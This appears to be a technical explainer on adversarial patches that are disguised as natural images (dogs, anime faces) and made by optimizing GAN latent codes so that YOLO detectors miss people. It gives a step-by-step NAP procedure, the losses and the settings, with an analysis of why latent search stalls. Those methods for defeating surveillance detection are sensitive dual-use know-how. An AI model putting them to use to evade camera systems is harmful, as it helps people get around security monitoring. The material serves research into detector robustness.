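# Adversarial patches generated by searching GAN latent spaces

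## Background: patches, detectors and image generators

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image that makes a vision model fail wherever someone places or prints it. For example, a person might wear one on a T-shirt so that a camera system that normally detects people misses them. Early patches were loud, blotchy patterns because researchers optimized them almost only for attack strength. Since 2021, several groups have made patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a flower. They use a generator, the part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In a procedure called latent search, they keep the generator's weights fixed and adjust the latent code until the resulting image also defeats the model under attack. The main open questions are how much attack strength a patch loses by looking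 natural and how natural it really looks to people.

Some attacks on object detectors now use diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator than GANs. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists four such attacks, which make patches or change the whole image.

### Visible patches and invisible perturbations

Much of the research on adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make a model err, concerns changes too small to notice. Given an image $x$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, with $\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, that makes the model mislabel $x+\delta$ while a person sees the same picture. This requires control over the pixels that enter the model. A printed attack has to pass through a printer and a camera, in uncontrolled light, and Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) explain in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for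 Surveillance* that an imperceptible pattern usually loses its effect in the process. They also describe an exception, a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) say that most physical attacks use patch-like textures because printing and photographing lose detail. Their standard of naturalness for such attacks is looser than imperceptibility, requiring only that they be "perceptible but not conspicuous".

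Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the size limit altogether. Their patch replaces part of the image outright, and they optimized it to work in any scene. In their notation an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ pastes the patch $p$ into the image $x$ at location $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of scale. The attacker then solves

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

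where $\hat y$ is the label that the attacker wants. Averaging over many images, locations and transformations (expectation over transformation, or EOT) is what makes a single patch usable in scenes the attacker has never photographed. On a picture of a tabletop with a banana, the classifier VGG16 reported "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table it reported "toaster" with 99%. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster, the control, worked far less well.

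Brown and colleagues also made one patch resemble a tie-dye pattern, gave it the outline of a peace sign, and found that it kept much of its effectiveness. They did not think disguise was essential, because many systems run with nobody checking the inputs, and a person who notices a patch may take it for art. The case for natural-looking patches therefore depends on settings where a human observer matters, such as a guarded entrance.

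### What a detector outputs

A classifier outputs one label for a whole image, whereas a detector outputs a box and a label for each object. YOLO, the family of detectors that most of these attacks target, produces every box in a single pass through the network. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a grid and had each cell predict several boxes. Each box has a position, a width and height, and a confidence score, which they defined as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Each cell also predicts the probability of each class, assuming it contains an object. Multiplying a box's confidence score by its cell's probability for a class, such as "person", gives the box's score for that class.

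YOLOv2 predicts class scores for each box instead of each cell. Its grid is 32 times coarser than the input image, and each cell has five candidate boxes, so a 416 × 416 pixel image yields 13 × 13 cells and 845 candidates. Each candidate has four numbers for the box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object) and one score per class. Software then discards candidates below a threshold and merges duplicates. A person goes undetected if every candidate box that covers them falls below the threshold, and an attacker can cause this by lowering the objectness score, the person score or their product.

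Some later YOLO versions don't offer the same choice of score. According to *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), YOLOv7 still has an objectness score, while for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 the attack minimizes the highest class score.

### The pixel-optimized patch of Thys et al.

The reference point for patches that hide people is the one in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019). Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose and have no fixed spot for a patch. Thys and colleagues wanted a cardboard patch, about 40 cm on each side, that anyone could hold in front of their body to avoid detection by YOLOv2.

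They began by running the detector over the INRIA dataset, a collection of pedestrian photographs, to obtain a box for each person. They placed the current patch, which started as random pixel values, at a fixed position in each box, after rotating it by up to 20 degrees and randomly varying its scale, brightness, contrast and noise. Then they ran the detector again on the altered images and computed the loss

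$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}.$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest score that the detector still gives in the image. $L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, sums each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, so minimizing it favours smooth transitions. The detector's weights stay frozen. The gradient passes back through the whole detector to the patch, and the optimizer changes the patch's pixels directly.

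Thys and colleagues tried three versions of $L_{obj}$. Minimizing the person score alone tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. One patch that minimized the product of objectness and person score came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. Minimizing objectness alone worked best, and the detector then found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. The patch had to be near the centre of the person, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different architecture.

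This loss doesn't measure whether a patch looks ordinary to a person. Printable colours and smooth transitions rule out fine noise but still allow an enormous number of strange images, and the optimizer settles on whichever lowers the detector's score. Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, describe the typical result as "bright saturated colors with uncanny patterns" and argue that a wearer would probably get caught before carrying out the attack. That is plausible if a guard is watching the same doorway as the camera, but the patch's appearance matters much less where nobody is watching.

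### Generators and latent codes

A GAN consists of two networks that researchers train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined a generator $G$, which maps a random input $z$ to an image, and a discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts $D$ to separate real images from generated ones, and $G$ to make $D$ wrong:

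$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

They proved that, with unlimited capacity, this game reaches its optimum exactly when the generator's images have the same distribution as the training images. $D$ then outputs ½ for every image. Real networks only approximate this optimum. The attacker needs only the generator to make patches.

The input $z$ is the latent code. In the generators discussed here, its entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 99.7% of them lie between −3 and 3. Roughly speaking, outputs resemble natural images when the code is similar to those the generator received in training. A code whose entries are all 40 is far outside that range, and there is no reason to expect a recognizable picture from it. What counts as "natural" also depends on the training set, since a generator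 trained on cartoon faces produces cartoon faces.

An attacker who searches over codes can only use patches that the generator can produce from a permitted code. This restriction is an image prior. Hu and colleagues used two generators.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. BigGAN is class-conditional, meaning that it takes a class label as well as the latent code $z$, so an attacker can set the label to "dog" and search only images of dogs. In the version that Hu and colleagues used, $z$ has 120 numbers and the image has 49,152 pixel values (128 × 128, in three colours). Brock and colleagues also found that redrawing any entry of $z$ above a chosen threshold improves individual images but reduces their variety. They called this the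 truncation trick, and it closely resembles the limits that patch attacks place on $z$.

In StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), an eight-layer network first converts the 512 numbers of $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, which then controls the image at every layer of the generator. For faces, the coarse layers control pose and face shape, and the fine layers mostly control the colour scheme. StyleGAN2, a revision described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), removed blob-shaped artefacts that ran through the original's images and made the mapping from code to image smoother. Hu and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 trained on anime characters, so every patch it generates is an anime face.

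### How researchers score the attacks

A detector's predicted box counts as correct if the area of its intersection with the true box, divided by the area of their union, reaches some threshold, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people for whom the detector outputs a correct box. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, and varying it traces a precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under this curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. When person is the only class, AP and mAP are equal, and papers use the names interchangeably.

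Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth, so the unattacked score is always 100% and a lower score means a stronger patch. People the detector missed on the clean images are not counted, so the score measures the damage done by the patch, not the detector's real-world accuracy. Covering part of a person with anything does some harm, so 100% is not the right baseline for a patch. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, a plain white patch lowered the score of the small detector YOLOv4tiny to 59.66%.

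Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), for example, averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires more precise boxes than a threshold of 0.5 alone. A drop in mAP can also overstate an attack's effect. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes patches that split the box around a person into several smaller ones. Each fragment counts as an error, but a self-driving car would still brake for the "smaller" pedestrian.

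For printed patches, researchers more often report detection recall, the share of people in the footage that the detector still finds, or the attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack achieves its aim. The aim may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack), any wrong label, or a missed person. Some failures would have happened without a patch, for instance at a steep viewing angle, so *AdvScene* (2026) adds attack gain, which measures only the additional failures that the patch causes. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames, as papers usually report them, do not allow a fair comparison between patches.

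A score also depends on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim model's internals and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must either query the model and learn from its outputs or optimize the patch on other models and hope that it also works on the victim. Transfer is success against a model that the patch was not optimized on. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimizing a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth.

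### Latent search before patches

Researchers searched generators' inputs for adversarial images before they used this approach to make patches. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN together with an "inverter", a network that maps an existing image back to a latent code. Starting from the code of an image, such as a handwritten digit, they sampled other codes at increasing distances from it, generated the images and queried the classifier until its prediction changed. They kept the nearest code that changed the prediction. The search needs no gradients, and the resulting digits look like handwriting. In one example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made a network classify it as a 3.

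In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They fixed a class in a class-conditional GAN and searched for a latent code $z$ that minimized a loss with three terms. The first raised the victim's confidence in a wrong label, the second kept $z$ near a randomly drawn code, and the third kept the image recognizable to a separate classifier as the intended class. Because there was no original image to supply the true label, they had five crowd workers label each result and took the majority vote. Against a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, 88.8% of their images succeeded, meaning that people recognized the intended digit and the classifier did not. This does not contradict the guarantee, which does not cover images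 generated from scratch.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) raised an objection that applies in principle to any attack with a fixed generator. The generator cannot adapt if the defender trains the classifier on the images that the search finds. In the paper's experiments, this defence worked quickly against the method of Song and colleagues.

Earlier latent-space attacks fed whole images to a classifier as digital files. A patch fills only part of the scene and has to work on many people or backgrounds, often after printing. But unlike those images, it can depict anything that looks ordinary. In 2021 Hu and colleagues applied latent search to patches against object detectors, using the detector's gradients to update the latent code. Their attack is now known as NAP (naturalistic adversarial patch). Doan and colleagues used latent search to make flower patches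 against image classifiers, in an attack called TnT.

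## How the latent code is optimized against a detector

The NAP attack of Hu and colleagues uses much the same loop as the pixel optimization of Thys and colleagues, except that it adjusts a latent code, which a generator turns into the patch.

### The steps of the search

The search below uses BigGAN as the generator and a YOLO detector as the target. Steps 2 to 7 repeat for every batch of training photographs.

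1. Draw a latent code $z$ of 120 numbers from a standard normal distribution, and set BigGAN's class label to "dog".
2. Generate the patch, $P=G(z)$.
3. Paste $P$ on the clothing of each person in eight photographs. The detector's own boxes on the clean photographs determine where the people are.
4. Run the detector on the altered photographs. For each one, take the box with the highest product of objectness and person score.
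5. Average these eight products and add 0.1 times the total variation of the patch. The result is the loss.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ by backpropagating through the detector, the pasting operation and the generator.
7. Change $z$ so as to lower the loss, then clip any entry that has left the permitted range.

The final patch is the generator's output after 1,000 passes through the training photographs. Step 6 requires white-box access to the detector. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) replaces that step with a gradient-free search.

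The gradient can pass through the pasting step because resizing a patch only takes weighted averages of its pixels. Each pasted pixel in the scene depends on a few patch pixels in known proportions, and its gradient flows back to them in those proportions. Each patch pixel therefore receives gradients from every pasted copy that affects one of the eight selected boxes, so the result is a single patch for many people rather than one tailored to a particular photograph. Hu and colleagues can also rotate or crease the patch before pasting it, which matters mainly for printed patches.

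### The loss

The total loss has two terms:

$$L_{total}=L_{det}+\lambda_{tv}L_{tv},\qquad \lambda_{tv}=0.1.$$

The detection loss for a batch of $N$ altered photographs $I'_1,\dots,I'_N$ is

$$L_{det}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[D^{\,j}_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{cls}(I'_i)\big],$$

where $D^{\,j}_{obj}$ is the objectness of box $j$ and $D^{\,j}_{cls}$ is its person score.

Because the objectness score and the person score are multiplied, the search can succeed by lowering either one. Each score also scales the gradient of the other. If objectness is 0.9 and the person score is 0.2, a small cut in the person score lowers the product 4.5 times as much as an equal cut in objectness. So once one score has fallen, the search tends to keep lowering it. Thys and colleagues obtained their best patch by minimizing objectness alone, but Hu and colleagues kept the product.

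Because the detection loss takes the maximum box score, only one box per photograph contributes a gradient. If a photograph shows two people whose best boxes score 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 0.9, and the 0.6 box has no influence until the higher score drops below 0.6. Hu and colleagues chose the maximum to speed up each iteration. It also suits the aim of hiding people, since a person is still detected if even one box remains.

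Other attacks define the detection loss differently. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, kept the generator fixed but included all objects in the image in the loss, to try to make one patch also suppress the objects around it. Faster R-CNN needs another adjustment because it first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu and colleagues kept only the detections labelled "person" and computed the loss from the one with the highest region-proposal score.

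The total variation of the patch is

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{r,c}\sqrt{a_{rc}^2+b_{rc}^2}.$$

Here $a_{rc}$ is the difference in value between the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ and its neighbour in the next row, and $b_{rc}$ is the difference between the same pixel and its neighbour in the next column. As printed, this is a sum over more than 16,000 pixels. If the square root averaged 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the sum would come to about 800. Even a tenth of that would swamp a detection loss that cannot exceed 1. The software therefore probably divides the sum by the number of pixels, although the formula leaves this out.

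Like the loss of Thys and colleagues, this one doesn't measure whether the patch looks natural. A smooth grey blur that hid people equally well would have a lower loss than a recognizable dog. Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran into this problem with their own version of the search, in which a BigGAN patch that was supposed to show a daisy had turned completely black after 7,000 epochs. The black patch still kept the detector from identifying one nearby person. In NAP, the generator and the limit on the code have to keep the picture natural, so the choice of both matters a great deal.

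*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) reuses this loss, minimizing the same maximum product and total variation, but backpropagates into a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

### The update and its settings

Hu and colleagues print the update rule as

$$z_t=\kappa\big(z_{t-1}+\eta\nabla L_{total}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is the clipping function. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. A gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so adding it would raise the detector's score and make the patch rougher. Hu and colleagues themselves write that the optimization pushes the highest-scoring detection down, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe NAP as gradient descent. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, use the same detection loss and clipping function with a minus sign. The rule that fits the stated aim is

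$$z_t=\kappa\big(z_{t-1}-\eta\nabla L_{total}\big).$$

The clipping function treats each entry of the code separately:

$$\kappa(z)_i=\min\big(\max(z_i,-\tau),\tau\big).$$

The default latent limit, $\tau=50$, clips each entry to the range −50 to 50, so an entry of 52 becomes 50 and an entry of 12 is unchanged. Because this range is centred on zero rather than on the starting code, clipping does not keep the search near its starting point. Starting entries almost always lie between −3 and 3, so they can move a long way before being clipped.

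The main settings are these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 614, from INRIA, resized to 416 × 416 pixels |
| Optimizer | Adam, with $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\beta_2=0.999$ |
| Learning rate | 0.01, reduced after at least 50 epochs in which the loss changes by less than 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 8 (4 for YOLOv4, which needs more memory) |
| Epochs | 1,000 |
| Latent code | 120 numbers for BigGAN, 512 for StyleGAN2 |
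| Generator output | 128 × 128 pixels for BigGAN, 512 × 512 for StyleGAN2 |
| Patch size | 20% of the person's box |

An epoch is one pass through the training photographs. With eight photographs per batch, each epoch takes 77 updates, so a full run of about 1,000 epochs takes about 77,000.

The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of each entry's gradient and squared gradient, and bases each update on the first average divided by the square root of the second. As a result, an entry usually moves by at most about 0.01 per update, however large its gradient is. An entry that starts near zero would need roughly 5,000 updates in a constant direction, or 65 epochs, to reach the limit of 50, and a full run is many times longer than that.

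Lin and colleagues complain that earlier natural-looking patches, including NAP's, took "huge efforts on careful hyperparameter tuning". They were promoting a competing method, but one of them, Jun-Cheng Chen, also co-wrote the NAP paper.

### How a latent step differs from a pixel step

Pixel optimization and latent search can use the same detector, photographs and loss, but they differ in which changes a single step can make to the patch.

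Write the patch as a long list of pixel values, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those values. Each entry of $g$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. A step of plain gradient descent on the pixels changes the patch by

$$\Delta P_{pixel}=-\eta g.$$

In latent search, the attacker can change the patch $P$ only by changing $z$. A small change $\Delta z$ changes $P$ by approximately $J\Delta z$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, the table of derivatives $J_{ij}=\partial P_i/\partial z_j$. Each column of $J$ is an image showing how the patch changes when one entry of $z$ increases slightly.

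By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\mathsf T}g$. Each of its entries is the dot product of $g$ with one column of $J$, so it is large when raising that latent number would change the patch in a way that strongly affects the loss. The latent step is $\Delta z=-\eta J^{\mathsf T}g$, and the patch changes by

$$\Delta P_{latent}\approx J\Delta z=-\eta JJ^{\mathsf T}g.$$

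The only difference from the pixel step is the matrix $JJ^{\mathsf T}$. The gradient can be split into two parts, $g=g_{\parallel}+g_{\perp}$, where $g_{\parallel}$ is a linear combination of the columns of $J$ and $g_{\perp}$ is orthogonal to all of them. Since $J^{\mathsf T}g_{\perp}=0$, $g_{\perp}$ has no effect on the step. It may describe a very effective change to the patch, but a small change to the current code can't produce it.

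To first order, a pixel step lowers the loss by $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$ and a latent step lowers it by $\eta\lVert J^{\mathsf T}g\rVert^2$. The second quantity is never negative, so a sufficiently small latent step doesn't raise the loss. But it is zero wherever the whole gradient lies in $g_{\perp}$. Latent search stops at such points even if $g$ is large, while pixel optimization stops only where $g$ is zero.

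Adam rescales the entries of $J^{\mathsf T}g$ and mixes in earlier gradients, but the result is still a change in $z$, so to first order the patch can still change only by a combination of the columns of $J$.

For NAP's BigGAN, $J$ has 120 columns of 49,152 entries each, one for every pixel value. At any code, the generator can therefore move the patch in at most 120 independent directions out of 49,152, or about 0.24%. If $g$ pointed in a random direction, projecting it onto those 120 directions would keep on average 0.24% of its squared length. The real share could be much higher, because a detector's gradient is not random and some of it presumably concerns shapes and colours that a generator can change. For the StyleGAN2 used in the same paper, the ratio is 512 to 786,432, or about 0.07%.

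Pixel optimization has less freedom in practice than these ratios suggest. The boxes around people cover between 0.2% and 44.8% of the image in the INRIA photographs, so a patch that takes up 20% of a box is always smaller than 128 × 128 pixels once pasted. For a distant person, the patch shrinks to a small fraction of that size. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so much of the finest detail never reaches the detector in either attack.

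### A four-pixel example

Take a patch with four pixels and a generator with two latent numbers. Raising the first latent number brightens pixels 1 and 2 equally, and raising the second brightens pixels 3 and 4 equally. The columns of the Jacobian are

$$u_1=\frac{(1,1,0,0)}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{(0,0,1,1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose the gradient is $g=(1,-1,2,0)$. To lower the loss, pixel 1 should get darker, pixel 2 brighter and pixel 3 much darker, while pixel 4 makes no difference.

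Pixel optimization does exactly this. The patch changes by $-\eta(1,-1,2,0)$, and to first order the loss falls by

$$\eta(1^2+1^2+2^2+0^2)=6\eta.$$

In latent search, the dot product of $g$ with $u_1$ is $(1-1)/\sqrt2=0$. The generator can only brighten or darken pixels 1 and 2 together, so the benefit from one cancels the harm from the other. The dot product with $u_2$ is $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$. The latent step is therefore $-\eta(0,\sqrt2)$, and the patch changes by

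$$-\eta\sqrt2\,u_2=-\eta(0,0,1,1).$$

The loss falls by only $2\eta$. The generator cannot darken pixel 3 alone, so pixel 4 gets darker too, although this does not help the attack. The lost part of the gradient is $g_{\perp}=(1,-1,1,-1)$, whose squared length of 4 accounts for the difference.

Tripling the latent step size would bring the reduction back to $6\eta$ in this linear example, but it is fairer to compare steps that change the patch by the same amount. Per unit of change, the pixel step lowers the loss by $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ and the latent step by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the latent step is about 58% as efficient. If the gradient were $(1,-1,0,0)$, the latent step would be zero at any step size, while a pixel step would still lower the loss by $2\eta$.

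### Unequal directions in real generators

In the example, both latent numbers change the patch by the same amount, but in real generators their effects are far less equal. If the second latent number moved the patch only a tenth as far, the change to the patch would shrink by a factor of 100, to $-0.01\eta(0,0,1,1)$. The factor of ten enters twice because $J^{\mathsf T}$ shrinks the gradient that reaches the code, and $J$ then shrinks the effect of the resulting step on the patch. Plain gradient descent on the code therefore strongly favours directions in which the generator's output changes quickly.

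*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measured this unevenness in several pretrained GANs. Wang and Ponce computed a matrix equivalent to $J^{\mathsf T}J$ at randomly chosen codes. Its eigenvalues give the squared rate of image change along each independent latent direction, and they spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. The top 29 of 128 directions accounted for 99% of the eigenvalue sum in a BigGAN closely related to the one in NAP, as did the top 7 of 512 in a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. Wang and Ponce measured image change with a network that approximates human judgments of similarity, but plain pixel differences gave almost the same matrices.

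The fast directions tend to have recognizable meanings. In BigGAN, they changed which way an animal's head faced, its distance and its size, while slower ones changed the background, the shading or barely visible details. Plain gradient descent would therefore mostly turn or resize the dog in a dog patch, unless the detector's gradient strongly favoured the slower changes.

Adam makes up for some of this by scaling the step for each latent number separately. That works well only when the fast and slow directions line up with individual latent numbers instead of mixing many of them. In a test of finding codes that reproduce given images, Wang and Ponce rotated the coordinates of the latent space to line up with the measured directions before running Adam. For BigGAN and photographs from ImageNet, the average mismatch fell from 0.189 to 0.162 on their perceptual scale. Hu and colleagues describe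 no such adjustment, so NAP may miss stronger patches even within the 120 available directions.

The lost part of the gradient may be mostly fine texture, but this is harder to establish. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) gives some support. Its attack alters whole images in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The resulting changes were smooth and mainly low-frequency, whereas pixel optimization often produces noise that resembles fine texture. However, the attack also periodically smooths the latent code, which accounts for part of the difference, and it targets classifiers instead of detectors.

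### What the linear picture omits

The formula with $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ holds only for a very small step from one particular code. $J$ changes with $z$, so the 120 directions in which the patch can move also change over the 77,000 updates. The patch moves along a surface inside the space of all patches. This surface is flat in the four-pixel example but curved in a real generator, where a long search can therefore reach patches that no combination of the initial columns of $J$ would produce.

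The surface still has at most 120 dimensions. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that this limit drastically reduces the available directions and often makes latent attacks stall. They instead add the difference between two generated images to an existing photograph. With $k$ latent numbers, such differences can fill a set of up to $2k$ dimensions, which would be 240 for NAP's BigGAN. But their setting is stricter than NAP's, because they want a small change to one given photograph and use only the labels that a classifier returns. NAP can use any picture of a dog and has the detector's gradient at every step.

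The generator's curvature can also make the search stop at a poor solution. Suppose a generator has one latent number $z$, limited to the range −3 to 3, and the one pixel that matters has the value $z^3-3z$. Suppose also that the detector's score rises in proportion to that pixel. An attacker who could change the pixel directly would keep darkening it to lower the score. An attacker who starts from $z=0$ and follows the gradient in small steps arrives at $z=1$, where the pixel has the value −2 and the slope is zero. Every small change from there makes the attack worse, so the search stops. Starting from $z=-2$, the same procedure moves the other way and reaches the limit at $z=-3$, where the pixel has the value −18. Because the detector's response is linear, the generator alone causes the search to stop early at $z=1$.

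Gradient search of a GAN's latent space can also fail in other fields. *Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that gradient search for a latent code whose image fits a set of physical measurements could fail even when the measurements depended linearly on the image. The evidence closest to NAP comes from *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (2020), in which Huh, Zhang and colleagues searched BigGAN's latent space for codes that reproduce given photographs. Gradient methods frequently got stuck in poor local minima, where any small change to the code makes the match worse, and needed several random starts.

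Reproducing one particular photograph is probably harder than hiding people from a detector, because many different dog pictures might lower the detector's score. The detector is also nonlinear, though, which adds more places where the search can get stuck. The theory doesn't establish how often NAP gets stuck, but the results from different starting codes give some indication.

### Why the starting code matters

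Hu and colleagues made three patches from different starting codes to see how much the starting code matters. They tested the patches against YOLOv4tiny, without rotations or other distortions in training or testing. According to the supplement, the scores averaged 14.95 mAP, with a standard deviation of 4.44. The patch reported in the main paper scored 8.67.

Judging by the captions in the supplement, the reported patch appears to be one of those three. If so, the three scores, with a mean of 14.95, add up to 44.85, and subtracting the reported patch's 8.67 leaves 36.18 for the other two. Given the standard deviation, those two scores must be nearly equal, at about 18.1 each. One starting point therefore led to a patch with less than half the score of either of the others.

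The supplement repeats the comparison for six kinds of distortion during training, such as creases and blur. In all six, the patch shown in the main paper scores lower than the average from three starting points when tested without distortion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the starting point. They add in a footnote that they "further optimized each patch for better performance" after an initial version of the paper, but do not say whether this included trying more starting points.

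Picking the best of several starts is reasonable for measuring what a determined attacker can achieve, because an attacker needs only one good patch. It is misleading for comparing two methods unless both get the same number of attempts. For a single run of NAP against this detector, the average of about 15 is a better estimate than 8.67, though it is imprecise because it comes from only three runs.

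The starting code also makes one result in the main paper harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained one patch on INRIA alone and another on INRIA together with MPII, a collection of photographs of people in various activities. On the INRIA test images, the first patch scored 8.67 and the second scored 18.45. They suggest that the two collections differ too much for joint training to help. But they used a different starting code for each patch, and the two weaker starting codes apparently scored close to 18.45 with INRIA alone, so a worse starting code could explain the whole gap.

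Some of this variation might have nothing to do with the generator. Training also involves other random choices, such as the order of the photographs, and pixel-optimized patches vary between runs too. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) reports that success rates varied considerably across ten runs of pixel optimization that differed only in random seed. In the same paper, starting the patch as black, white, grey or random noise made no clear difference to the result, although one kind of noise led to faster convergence. By contrast, four seeds gave similar results for the pedestrian patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). These experiments used different detectors, data and losses, so they can't show whether latent search is more sensitive to chance than pixel optimization. Testing that would require running both attacks against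 the same detector with many seeds each.

One remedy is to run the search from several starting codes and keep the best patch. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) recommends this for reproducing images, but warns that getting a stable result may take too many starts to be practical. For NAP, each additional start requires another 77,000 updates. It would take less computation to generate many random patches, measure each one's loss once and start the search from the best, although a good starting score does not guarantee a good final one.

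Other methods make the search less likely to get stuck. Huh and colleagues got better matches by alternating gradient steps with a method that samples a population of codes and shifts it towards the better ones. Lin and colleagues add noise to the patch before every update, then remove it with the diffusion model. They found that this randomness gave them more directions for improving the attack while keeping the picture natural.

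Yan and colleagues let the subject of the picture change as well. They too use a diffusion model, which generates an image from a text prompt and a latent code. When they fixed the prompt and optimized only the code against YOLOv3, the result depended strongly on the prompt. At 512 × 512 pixels, the detector's AP was 24.24 with a prompt for a dog, 53.88 with a cat on a windowsill, and 60.11 with a field of sunflowers. They then made the word for the subject adjustable too, so that a patch could begin as a dog and turn into something else. At 256 × 256 pixels, this lowered the AP from 56.53 to 22.87. In NAP, the class label stays fixed throughout the search, so if dogs are a poor choice against a particular detector, the attacker has to pick another class and start again.

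## What keeps the patch looking like a natural image

A search that follows the detector's gradient can move the latent code far outside the range the generator was trained on, so the patch may look unnatural even if the generator's weights stay fixed.

In *AdvART*, Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) ran NAP from several starting codes and got unrealistic patterns with both BigGAN and StyleGAN. They were promoting a rival attack, so they had a motive to show NAP's failures, but Hu and colleagues report something similar. When Hu's group added random blur or occlusion to the patch during training, the search often became unstable and the patches looked unrealistic, so they left both distortions out of their other experiments.

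NAP has two safeguards against such results: a limit on the entries of the code and, with BigGAN, a fixed class label.

### How much the latent limit permits

After each update, NAP clips every entry of the code to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Hu and colleagues reason that the normal distribution is densest at the origin, so codes closer to it are more likely to produce realistic images. They say users can adjust $\tau$, which is 50 by default, to trade realism for attack strength.

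We can judge how tight a limit is by comparing it with ordinary codes. A code of 120 standard normal numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{120}\approx 11$, nearly always between 9 and 13. Its largest entry in absolute value is usually close to 2.8. The table below gives the number of entries that clipping would change in a typical draw and the length of the longest code that each limit allows, $\tau\sqrt{120}$.

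| Latent limit $\tau$ | Entries clipped, out of 120 | Longest permitted code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 38 | 11 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33 |
| 10 | practically none | 110 |
| 50 | practically none | 548 |

With $\tau=1$, even the longest permitted code is no longer than an ordinary draw. With $\tau=50$, it can be fifty times as long.

People who use GANs to make pictures choose much smaller limits than NAP's default of 50. Brock and colleagues illustrate their truncation trick, which redraws large entries instead of clipping them, with thresholds of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.04. As the threshold approaches zero, the pictures of each class converge on a single typical one, so an attacker with a very small limit would have almost nothing to search. *Your Local GAN* (2019), which introduces another image generator, recommends a threshold of 2 as a good compromise between photorealism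 and enough variety to reproduce arbitrary photographs.

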